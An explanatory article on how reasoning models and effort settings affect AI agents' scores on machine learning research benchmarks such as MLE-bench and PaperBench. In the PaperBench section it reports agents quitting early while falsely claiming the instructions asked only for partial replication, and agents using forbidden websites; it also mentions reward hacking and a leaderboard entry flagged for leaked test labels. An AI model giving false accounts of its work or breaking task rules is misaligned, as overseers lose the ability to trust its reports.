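# Reasoning models and test-time compute on machine learning research benchmarks

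## Reasoning models, effort settings and the benchmarks

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a developer lets it run programs and read their output. Since 2024, researchers have tested such agents on ordinary machine learning work, such as training a model for a prediction contest, rebuilding the experiments of a published paper, or improving a piece of training code. Over the same period, developers began to train the leading models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and then to offer a setting that controls how much reasoning they write. Scores on the machine learning tests also rose. The question is how much of that rise came from the reasoning, and how the reasoning contributed.

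### How a reasoning model differs from a standard one

A standard model such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, is trained first to predict the next token across a very large body of text and then to give answers that people find helpful. It can write out intermediate steps when prompted, but its developers did not train it to use long chains of steps effectively. OpenAI did train o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, to do this. The company added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, to improve the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learns at this stage to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one fails. Debugging and planning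 seem to require the same skills, but OpenAI's evidence came from mathematics, science questions and programming contests.

OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy on a school mathematics competition against computation. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation used when running the model. Both plots show computation on a logarithmic axis, so steady gains required multiplying the computation.

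Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning, but not always. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists open models of both kinds. DeepSeek-R1 learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning, while Phi-4-reasoning learned from selected examples of written-out reasoning.

A comparison of o1 with GPT-4o therefore combines the effects of different training and far more text per answer. The research group Epoch AI tried to separate these effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that runs with or without "extended thinking". With extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning it on multiplied the output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI estimated that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement on science and mathematics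 questions. That estimate assumes that the two Claude models differ only in reasoning training, and Epoch AI calls its figures highly uncertain.

A reasoning-effort setting isolates the second change, because it alters how much a model reasons without changing its weights (the numbers fixed by training). OpenAI's developer guide lists seven values (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), but each model accepts only some of them; GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none". The setting only guides the amount of reasoning, so a model still writes less on an easy problem than on a hard one. A single response may contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the user pays for but does not see. "Medium" is not guaranteed to produce the same amount of reasoning in two different models, so comparisons of effort are cleanest within one model.

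### Three places to spend computation

When a model answers a single question, the effort setting mostly determines how much test-time compute it uses. An agent that works for ten hours can use more compute by reasoning longer before each action or by taking more actions before it finishes. The experimenter can also run the whole task several times and keep one of the results.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, a study of agents that operate websites, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that taking another step gives an agent new information from outside, whereas further thinking only reorganises what it already has. When they prompted their agent to think again before acting, it changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly to reorder subtasks. The argument applies in part to machine learning, where five minutes of training might show whether a run diverges on a particular dataset, which an agent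 can't establish by thinking. But a step on a website takes seconds and a step in machine learning can take hours, so thinking that prevents one bad step is much more valuable in machine learning.

Researchers report the effect of more runs as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or as best-of-k, the score of the run selected as best. A time budget alone does not show how the time was divided among runs. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do unaided, a one-hour budget meant two 30-minute runs, with only the better one counted. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) divided 24 hours into four runs of six hours or two of twelve. The distinction between one run and many is even less clear in systems such as AIDE, a program built for Kaggle contests, which drafts many candidate solutions within a single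 run and searches among them as branches of a tree. For this reason, Hariri and colleagues warn against treating different uses of test-time compute as one interchangeable "budget".

### One turn of the loop

AIDE is a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and determines when the run ends. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the record of the work so far, and the model writes some reasoning and then a command or a piece of code. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the record.

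*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to write Python functions. About 70 turns in, the agent ran the evaluation script on the trained model and got an error because a configuration file was missing. The agent reasoned that Gemma 3 needs this file because it handles images as well as text, and wrote a line of code to fetch the file from the original model. The scaffold executed the line, and the evaluation then ran successfully.

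With more thought per step, the agent could weigh several causes of the error before trying a fix, instead of acting on the first. Additional steps can be used once the evaluation works, when the agent can either stop or train again, as this one did. Additional runs use separate copies of the agent, each starting with an empty record, so a second copy may never hit that error or may hit a worse one.

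Earlier in the same run, a single step took more than half of the total time, which was 9 hours and 20 minutes over 104 turns. The agent started training on about 203,000 examples, and the job timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes. It was 38% done, and the progress bar showed another nine hours remaining. A rough estimate of the training time beforehand would probably have prevented this.

Scaffolds also differ in how much they let effort change what an agent does. *FML-bench* (2025), a test of machine learning research, instructs agents to propose an idea, edit the code, execute a fixed list of commands, fix errors, record the result, and repeat up to a set number of iterations. Higher effort can improve the work within each iteration, but it cannot add iterations beyond that limit. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the combination of model, scaffold and effort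 as what it tests.

### Why the context window limits all this

The record has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once, and hidden reasoning also takes up space there. A model can run out of room even without tools. In *s1* (2025), a study of test-time compute, a prompt that allowed up to 512 reasoning steps led to responses longer than the window on 12 of 30 competition mathematics problems.

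Agents fill the context window faster, because code, error messages and training logs pile up next to the reasoning. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tried a general-purpose scaffold that often overfilled its window by opening files thousands of lines long. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, has a window of 400,000 tokens, but its runs in the experiments of Rank and colleagues averaged roughly a million tokens or more. When the window fills, the scaffold uses compaction, which shortens the record so that the agent can continue. Shen and colleagues used a cruder version for their web agents, keeping every past action but only the three most recent observations. All such methods lose information, and an agent that loses the reason an approach failed may well try it again.

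The GPT-5.6 models are the first from OpenAI to keep their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation in context by default. Dropping that reasoning saves space, but the agent may then have to work out the same thing twice.

More reasoning per step therefore leaves room for fewer steps in a run, because both use the same context window. Separate runs each start with an empty window, but nothing learned in one run carries over to the next, and someone still has to choose the best result.

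### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from five benchmarks. MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues) is built from past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can rebuild published research without the original code. RE-Bench, from METR, consists of research engineering problems that are also the hardest machine learning tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). PostTrainBench covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, and AI4AI-Bench covers the design of training algorithms. The A10, H100 and B300 in the table are Nvidia GPUs, the chips used to train models, listed here from least to most powerful.

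| Benchmark | Task | Time limit | Hardware | Score | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | 75 past Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | One A10, 36 virtual CPUs | Share of attempts good enough for a medal | Human leaderboard of each competition |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | Replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference | None in the rules | None in the rules; one A10 for the re-run of the finished code | Weighted share of the criteria met, averaged over papers | Machine learning PhDs on three papers: 41.4% after 48 hours, best of three attempts |
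| RE-Bench, METR | 7 research engineering problems | 8 hours, with shorter and longer budgets for comparison | Nearly the same environment for agents and humans | Continuous score on each problem | 71 attempts by 61 experts: 0.64 on average after 8 hours |
| PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues | Train one of 4 small models for one of 7 tests | 10 hours | One H100 | Weighted average over the tests | The developers' own instruction-tuned versions: 51.1% |
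| AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues | Improve the training algorithm in 10 research repositories | 4 hours, then a clean run of up to 12 hours | One B300 | Scale from 0 to 1 | The algorithm already in the repository: 0.1 |

MLE-bench and PaperBench scores measure different things. The threshold for a medal on MLE-bench depends on how many teams entered the contest. Bronze means the top 10% in a contest with a thousand teams or more, and the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The agent can use a tool to check whether the grader can score its submission file, but the tool does not reveal the score. In PaperBench, each paper has its own tree of pass-or-fail criteria, with 8,316 in total across the 20 papers, and a language model judges whether they are met. Some criteria cover whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether its results match the paper.

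Rank and colleagues weight each test in PostTrainBench by 1 / (instruction-tuned score − untrained score), which gives more weight to tests where professional post-training improves the score only slightly. On AI4AI-Bench, a model that carries no information about the task gets 0, the repository's own algorithm gets 0.1, and the best attainable value gets 1.0. Scores above the baseline are 0.1 + 0.9f, where f is the fraction of the distance from the baseline to the best attainable value that the agent closed. A score of 0.2 therefore means that the agent closed one ninth of that distance.

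### Planning, debugging or exploration

A reasoning model or a higher effort setting could raise one of these scores for three obvious reasons. The agent may choose a better approach (a planning gain), make more of its attempts work (a debugging gain), or test more ideas or more varied ones (an exploration gain). Reward hacking, which raises the score without doing the task as intended, does not count as any of these gains.

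Each candidate has its own observable sign. Debugging should show up as a higher share of valid submissions, and MLE-bench reports that share separately from medals. The relation is simple:

P(medal) = P(valid) × P(medal | valid)

Better debugging raises the first factor. Better planning should raise the second, because it means better choices among attempts that already work. But better debugging can also lower the second factor, even if the agent plans as well as before, because the attempts it fixes probably come from the harder competitions, where medals are rare.

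Measuring exploration requires counting experiments and checking how much they differ, since running the same script with ten learning rates adds little variety. Chi and colleagues count evaluations per run and classify the submitted code by whether it changes how the training run goes (its length or settings) or how the model learns (the objective or update rule). Changes to how the model learns are about as direct a sign of planning as any of the five benchmarks offers. *EXP-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark built from published experiments, likewise separates design from implementation and execution.

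Reading the logs of failed runs also helps, up to a point. Kwa and colleagues sorted 63 failures by GPT-4 and o1 into categories such as poor planning, faulty reasoning, repeating failed actions and premature abandonment. Abandonment fits none of the three explanations, because an agent that quits early misses the chance to make both repairs and experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how hard the three can be to separate. An agent has six hours to build a classifier for bird calls. At low effort, it loads a large pretrained audio model, but training crashes for lack of memory. The agent switches to a small model with a few hand-made features, submits a valid file and stops. At high effort, it hits the same crash but works out that the code is loading every recording at full length. It cuts the recordings into five-second clips, and training works. Training on clips is also fast, so the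 agent tries three clip lengths and submits the best model, which scores well above the small one.

Both files are valid, so the share of valid submissions shows no debugging gain, even though the better result depended on a repair. Both runs began with the same plan, so the high-effort run's better final approach is not clear evidence of better planning. Its log also contains extra experiments, but only the repair made them feasible. Counting steps would not settle the question, because a long log may reflect wide exploration or an agent that is stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. One test would be to give the low-effort agent the memory fix and let it continue. If it then tried the other clip lengths and caught up, the repair would explain the gap. If it submitted the first version that ran, exploration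 would explain part of the gap.

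## Working submissions in Kaggle competitions

In October 2024, Chan and colleagues ran four models on the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench, using the same scaffold, AIDE, and allowing up to 24 hours per competition. o1-preview, the only reasoning model of the four, won a medal in 16.9% of its runs, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o, the best of the standard models. o1-preview produced valid submissions more often, which explains more of that gap than the higher quality of its submissions does. The increase in valid submissions may reflect better debugging, depending on how much of that work AIDE leaves to the model.

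### What the model does inside AIDE

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe the tree that AIDE searches. Each node is a complete Python script together with its validation score, which the script measures on data held back from training. Each branch leads from a script to a revised version of it. AIDE calls the model for one of three jobs:

- **Draft.** The model outlines a short plan, such as a particular network architecture, and writes a script that carries it out.
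- **Debug.** The model gets a broken script with its error messages and repairs it without changing the approach.
- **Improve.** The model gets a working script and makes exactly one change, such as adding a regularisation technique, so that the effect on the score is easy to measure.

AIDE chooses each step by a fixed rule. It drafts scripts until it has a set number of first attempts, then debugs any broken script that has not reached its repair limit. If there are none, it improves the best working script. AIDE gives the model a summary of the ideas tried so far, their scores and hints from the error messages, rather than the full log of the run. At the end, AIDE submits the script with the best validation score.

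Under this design, a reasoning model can pull ahead only through the content of its scripts, meaning the approach in a draft, the repair in a debugging step, or the one change in an improvement. Persistence gives it no advantage, because AIDE keeps prompting every model until the 24 hours are up or the tree holds 500 scripts. The rule also decides when to drop a line of work, so the model can't gain by judging that better.

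Chan and colleagues chose settings that allowed a lot of debugging. AIDE could make up to 20 repairs in a row on one script, a script could run for nine hours, and a script that ran but wrote no submission file counted as broken. GPT-4o read the scripts' output even in o1-preview's runs, because that step relied on a feature of OpenAI's interface that returns answers in a fixed format. o1-preview's long reasoning was therefore used only to write code. In one pass through the 75 contests, o1-preview wrote 15 million tokens on average, or about 200,000 per contest.

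### Dividing the gap

The table shows results for all four models under AIDE, and for GPT-4o under two general-purpose scaffolds, OpenHands and MLAB. The last column is the medal rate divided by the share of valid files.

| Model and scaffold | Runs per contest | Left any file | Left a valid file | Won a medal | Medals among valid files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 16 | 98.4% | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
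| GPT-4o, AIDE | 36 | 70.7% | 54.9% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 3 | 68.9% | 51.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 3 | 46.3% | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 3 | 59.1% | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 3 | 65.6% | 44.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

o1-preview won 1.94 times as many medals per run as GPT-4o. It produced 1.51 times as many valid files, and a valid file from o1-preview was 1.29 times as likely to win a medal:

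16.9 / 8.7 = (82.8 / 54.9) × (20.4 / 15.8)

1.94 ≈ 1.51 × 1.29

Taking logarithms turns the factors into terms that add, which gives a fair way to divide the gain. The logarithm of 1.51 is about 62% of the logarithm of 1.94, so roughly three fifths of the gain comes from more valid submissions and two fifths from better ones. This share varies little with the threshold, as valid submissions account for 58% of the gap in beating the median human contestant and 65% of the gap in gold medals. Sampling error matters more. Given the standard errors, the factor of 1.29 could be anything from about 1.1 to 1.5, so o1-preview's valid submissions were probably better on average, by an uncertain margin.

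Nearly all of the difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview in the share of valid files comes from runs that left no file, which made up 29.3% of GPT-4o's runs and 1.6% of o1-preview's. The share of runs that ended with a file the grader rejected was practically the same, 15.8% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for o1-preview, so reasoning training apparently did not reduce this kind of failure. Chan and colleagues noticed that the agents did not always use the benchmark's file checker.

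A run may leave no file after 24 hours because the agent failed at debugging and no script ever worked, despite the 20 repairs allowed on each. But Chan and colleagues also saw agents execute commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory, which killed the process and ended the run early. The agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take, either. A model that avoids a crash by choosing a smaller network has planned better, but this also adds a valid file. The first factor is therefore an imperfect measure of debugging.

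### Why the split is only arithmetic

The calculation compares two averages over different sets of submissions. Per hundred runs, o1-preview produced 27.9 more valid files than GPT-4o and won 8.2 more medals. If o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o in the runs where GPT-4o would also have produced a valid file, then the 27.9 additional files earned all 8.2 additional medals, a rate of 29%. That is higher than either model's average, but possible if the files came from easy contests in which GPT-4o's code kept crashing. If the additional files instead came from hard contests and earned no medals, then all 8.2 medals came from better solutions in contests where both models could already submit. The averages are consistent with both cases, so the extra valid files could account for none of the additional medals, all of them, or any share in between.

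A little over half of the additional medals that o1-preview won compared with GPT-4o came from MLE-bench's 22 low-complexity contests, for which an experienced engineer would need under two hours to write a sensible solution, not counting training time. o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its runs on these contests, and GPT-4o in 19.0%. The rates were 8.8% and 3.2% on medium-complexity contests (two to ten hours of work), and 10.0% and 5.6% on high-complexity contests (more than ten hours).

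The type of data made a larger difference. On tabular contests, where the data is a table of rows and columns, o1-preview won medals in 18.9% of runs, GPT-4o in 18.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20.0% and Llama 3.1 405B in 17.5%. On text classification, o1-preview won medals in 11.7% of runs and GPT-4o in 1.2%. A script for a small table is short and fast, so less can break and better debugging would help little. Better work also may not raise scores much in tabular contests. In two of them, the top and median scores are almost the same, according to the benchmark's list of known problems.

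Some of the gap may also come from knowledge rather than reasoning, since o1-preview may know more about machine learning than GPT-4o or remember more about old Kaggle contests. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for memorisation by rewriting the contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and its medal rate barely changed (8.4% against 8.5%). They did not test any other model this way.

GPT-4o won 2.9 times as many medals as Llama 3.1 405B, though neither model has reasoning training. By the same calculation, valid files account for about two thirds of that difference. The figure is rough because Llama had only three runs per contest, but it suggests that valid files account for a large share of any stronger model's advantage under AIDE, whether or not it has reasoning training.

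GPT-4o won about twice as many medals with the AIDE scaffold as with OpenHands, a gain similar to that from switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview. The share of valid submissions rose only from 52.0% to 54.9%, so almost all of the gain came from better submissions. A first working script often produces a valid submission but seldom wins a medal, and OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements.

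A system can produce valid submissions more often and still win fewer gold medals. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict the results of machine learning experiments, compares several ways of steering AIDE on 17 contests. One of them, Fusion, produced valid files in 96.1% of runs, against 78.4% for plain AIDE, but won gold in 5.9%, against 11.8%. With three runs per contest, that difference is three gold medals, and Fusion's average position on the human leaderboards was about ten percentile points higher. Medal counts this small are a poor basis for judging which system plans better.

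### Reasoning for the ideas, a standard model for the code

A more direct test would use a reasoning model for planning and a standard model for coding, or the reverse. R&D-Agent, a scaffold from Microsoft researchers (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), makes this possible by dividing each step between two agents. The Researcher looks at the scores of earlier attempts and proposes an idea in words. The Developer turns the idea into code and uses error messages to repair it, first on a sample of the data, where mistakes show up quickly, and then on the full dataset.

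Yang and colleagues first tried o1-preview as both the Researcher and the Developer. They then tried o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, as the Researcher and GPT-4.1, a standard model, as the Developer. They reasoned that models like o1 are good at coming up with ideas, while GPT-4.1 is better at following instructions. The medal rate was 22.4% with o1-preview in both roles and 22.45% with the mixed pair.

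At face value, this result suggests that reasoning helps mainly with planning. The mixed pair, in which a standard model wrote and repaired all the code, did no worse than a system that reasoned at every step. If reasoning helped mainly with debugging, the mixed pair should have done worse.

The two setups differ in both roles, which confounds the comparison. o3 is newer than o1-preview, and its better ideas may have made up for weaker code from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is also newer than GPT-4o and may debug as well as o1-preview without any reasoning training. Microsoft states on the project's page that the mixed pair was meant to shorten each loop and cut costs, and shorter loops may also have left time to try more ideas. Separating these explanations would take at least two more setups: GPT-4.1 in both roles, and GPT-4.1 proposing ideas for o3 to code. Valid-submission rates for each setup would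 also help.

The mixed pair shows that a strong system can do without a reasoning model in the coding role, but not how much the reasoning model added in the other role.

Yang and colleagues also tested exploration more directly by running two lines of work with the mixed pair, each for up to 11 hours, with the history and failures of the first available to the second. The agent then spent the last two hours merging the best parts of both. The medal rate rose from 22.45% to 24.0%, a gain well within the variation between runs.

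By August 2025, R&D-Agent had reached 30.2% with the same pair of models, o3 and GPT-4.1. This improvement of nearly eight points was almost as large as the original gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. The rate on low-complexity contests stayed at 51.5%, while the medium tier rose from 7.9% to 19.3% and the high tier from 16.7% to 26.7%. Since the models were the same, their reasoning ability can't explain the rise, which came from elsewhere in the system or from how the team ran it.

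### Scores from 2024 to 2026

That problem persists throughout the benchmark's later history. Chan and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for other teams' results, and most entries use both a new model and a new scaffold. The table shows the main steps in that history. Its last two rows come from the comparison in *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that introduces a scaffold of the same name. The figures for AIDE differ slightly from those in the original study.

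| Date | Scaffold | Model | Hours per contest | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | 8.6% |
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
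| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2% |

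The highest score on the leaderboard is 77.8%, which Disarray reached in February 2026 with four models working together. The leaderboard marks that entry for using leaked test labels. ScienceFlow's 70.2% is the highest published score without such a mark, as of August 2026.

Many newer scaffolds search much more widely than AIDE does. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), a study of search and exploration on MLE-bench, introduces AIRA-dojo. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) describes Baidu's Famou-Agent as an evolutionary search. Several agents first write a varied pool of solutions. The system then divides the pool into separate populations, changes and recombines the solutions in each, and occasionally moves material between them.

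Among the few pairs of entries that use the same model, changing the scaffold makes a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 hours, Famou-Agent went from 43.6% to 59.6% between its first and second versions. With DeepSeek-R1 and 12 hours, InternAgent scored seven points more than ML-Master had three months earlier. Gains are smaller in pairs that keep the scaffold and change the model. Famou-Agent 2.0 rose from 59.6% to 64.4% when Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MLEvolve gained four points from switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro. These model changes all replace one reasoning model with another, so they measure general progress in models and not the value of reasoning.

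Time limits also complicate comparisons. PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24 with the same models, so 12-hour entries are at a disadvantage. R&D-Agent scored five points higher with GPT-5 than with the o3 and GPT-4.1 pair, in half the time, so the difference in the table probably understates the gain from the newer model. Operand reached 39.6% with GPT-5 set to low effort, more than R&D-Agent got from GPT-5. Because Operand had 24 hours and some help from other companies' models, its result is weak evidence about the effect of effort, but it does show that a high score on MLE-bench did not require a high effort setting.

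ScienceFlow is the clearest example of how much the scaffold now contributes. It periodically saves the agent's whole workspace, including trained models, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try something else. In a contest on telling icebergs from ships in radar images, the agent had stopped making progress with neural networks, so it went back to a saved state and trained decision-tree models on features the networks had already computed. Over the whole run, the validation error fell from 0.110 to 0.060.

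A separate controller monitors the training jobs and stops those that look unlikely to finish in time. In the same contest, it ended a job that was not using the GPU. When another heavy job could not start, the system ran a lighter one instead, which produced a valid file in 14 seconds. Chan and colleagues found that the agents of 2024 lacked this kind of judgement about time and hardware. In this system, much of that judgement comes from outside the agent that does the research.

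The Huawei team measured the contribution of each of these parts by removing it and leaving the model unchanged. On the 22 low-complexity contests, the full system won medals in 80.3% of runs. Removing the step that decides whether to continue or go back to a saved state lowered this to 66.7%, and removing the controller lowered it to 69.7%.

ScienceFlow could also use two GPUs, while the benchmark's default is one. The team estimates that a limit of one would have reduced the score to 63.6%, slightly below several earlier systems. ScienceFlow also used a corrected version of one contest whose test data had been faulty. Because of differences like these, *Praxist* (2026), which presents another scaffold, leaves the public leaderboard out of its comparison and reruns every system on the same machines.

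The medal rate also no longer separates the top entries well. On the low-complexity contests, six of the leading entries, using models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, have the same score of 80.3%. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of this levelling off comes from reducing each run to pass or fail. The medal rate, for example, doesn't change when a model's extra reasoning turns a narrow bronze into a clear gold.

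Since October 2024, no leaderboard entry that discloses its models has relied on a standard model alone, so the rise from 17% to 70% has no control for model type. Running GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in one of the 2026 scaffolds would show how much of that rise needed a reasoning model and how much came from saved workspaces, wider search and better use of the hardware. The closest thing to a controlled comparison on the leaderboard is still the first one, between GPT-4o and o1-preview in AIDE.

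## Stopping early when replicating papers

AIDE keeps prompting a model until time runs out, so the Kaggle results don't show whether a model would stop early if it could. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues let models decide when to stop. Most of the models they tested, including all three reasoning models, often quit before the 12-hour limit. When the team removed the option to quit, the score of o1, the successor to o1-preview, nearly doubled. o1 wrote far more code, but it got no more credit than before for running experiments and still none for matching the papers' results.

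### How PaperBench awards credit

The agent receives one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, along with clarifications from its authors. It must write the code for the paper's experiments from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. Agents used a forbidden website in 10 of 646 runs, which the team scored as zero. The submission must include a script that runs all the experiments. When the agent finishes, the team runs this script on a fresh machine, so the agent can't earn credit by copying the paper's numbers.

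The agent never sees the rubric, the tree of pass-or-fail criteria that determines its score. The 20 rubrics contain 3,674 criteria for code that looks correct, 4,076 for execution (such as evaluating a method on every dataset in a table) and 566 for matching results (such as one method beating another). Every branch has a weight for its importance to the paper, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

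branch score = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weights

Take an invented paper that proposes a new loss function (the quantity that training minimises) for image classifiers. The method branch has weight 1 and a single criterion, that the code for the loss is correct. The comparison branch has weight 2 and three criteria: the code can train one classifier with the new loss and one with the old (weight 1), both training runs take place (weight 1), and the new loss gives higher accuracy (weight 2). Suppose an agent writes all of this code correctly, but the script crashes when training starts. It gets full marks for the method and a quarter of the marks for the comparison:

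(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 3 = 50%

Fixing the crash raises the comparison score to 50% and the total score to 67%. The remaining third depends on whether the accuracy matches what the paper reported.

### A standard model in first place

Starace and colleagues first used a scaffold called BasicAgent, which gives the model a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. The model can work for up to 12 hours but can end the task earlier. They ran six models three times on each paper, with o1 and o3-mini set to high reasoning effort. The table also shows later runs with a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, and the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD. All figures are percentages of the available credit.

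| Model or group | Scaffold | Total | Code written | Code executed | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | BasicAgent | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | BasicAgent | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | BasicAgent | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
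| o1 | IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini | IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o1, 36 hours | IterativeAgent | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| PhDs, 48 hours, three papers only | None | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

With BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, came first and o3-mini, a reasoning model, came last, behind GPT-4o, so reasoning training did not determine the ranking. On MLE-bench, where AIDE controlled when runs ended, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet won fewer than half as many medals as o1-preview.

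The team read some of the logs to find out why. Every model except Claude often ended the task early, stating that it had either finished the replication or hit a problem it couldn't solve. o3-mini also had trouble using its tools. None of the models worked out how best to use the limited time.

The team had already tried to prevent early endings while designing BasicAgent. In trials, some models had only described a plan, and others had not read the whole paper. Reasoning models such as o1 were especially prone to attempting everything in one response, submitting a huge message with several pieces of code. The team renamed the "submit" tool "end task" and adjusted the instructions, but most models still stopped early, usually with the false explanation that the instructions required only a partial replication.

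Reasoning models may learn to stop early from the problems they are trained on. OpenAI reported o1's gains on mathematics and programming problems that end with a single answer, and a model trained mostly on such problems gets little practice at continuing for hours after a first attempt. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both standard models, also quit early.

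### Removing the option to stop

IterativeAgent has no tool for ending the task. It prompts the model for only the next step of the replication each time, and sends a follow-up message if the model replies without using a tool. With IterativeAgent, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

o1's average score went up on all 20 papers, if only barely on one or two, so a few lucky runs can't explain its gain. o3-mini's gain is less solid, because more than a third of it came from a single paper, on which its average went from 2% to about 46%. Claude's average fell on 14 of the 20.

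Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suit OpenAI's reasoning models better than Claude. They also expect that Claude might beat o1 if BasicAgent kept its original prompts but had no end-task tool, but they did not run that experiment. Without it, we can't tell how much of the rise in o1's score came from working longer and how much came from the advice to go one step at a time. Claude seldom quit early, so preventing it from quitting could help only a little, and the new prompts probably account for much of its decline.

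Later work with the same two scaffolds suggests that o3-mini's 2.6% was a poor measure of its ability. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used five of the papers and counted only the code criteria, taking the best of three runs. o3-mini scored 17.9% with BasicAgent, 24.6% with IterativeAgent and 42.3% with PaperCoder, a scaffold designed for rebuilding a paper's code. Switching from IterativeAgent to PaperCoder raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 27.0% to 52.2%. Providing tested code from related papers added another 10.9 points for o3-mini and 8.1 for DeepSeek-R1, so both models had lacked some knowledge of how others implemented similar methods.

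### What o1's extra work bought

IterativeAgent raised o1's credit for writing code from 19.5% to 43.3%. o1's credit for execution went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a change well within the sampling error, and its credit for results stayed at zero. Since almost all of o1's overall score of 24.4% came from code, the code criteria must make up a little over half of the total weight. The extra credit for code is therefore enough to explain the whole gain in the overall score.

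This is hardly a debugging gain by the definitions used so far, because better debugging should make more experiments run, and the additional code earned no additional execution credit. There is also little sign of exploration, which would require completed experiments to learn from. The simplest explanation is that o1 persisted, working through more of the paper and implementing each part. The agents' submitted scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the team allowed 12 hours. Very few of the experiments in a conference paper could finish in 5.5 minutes.

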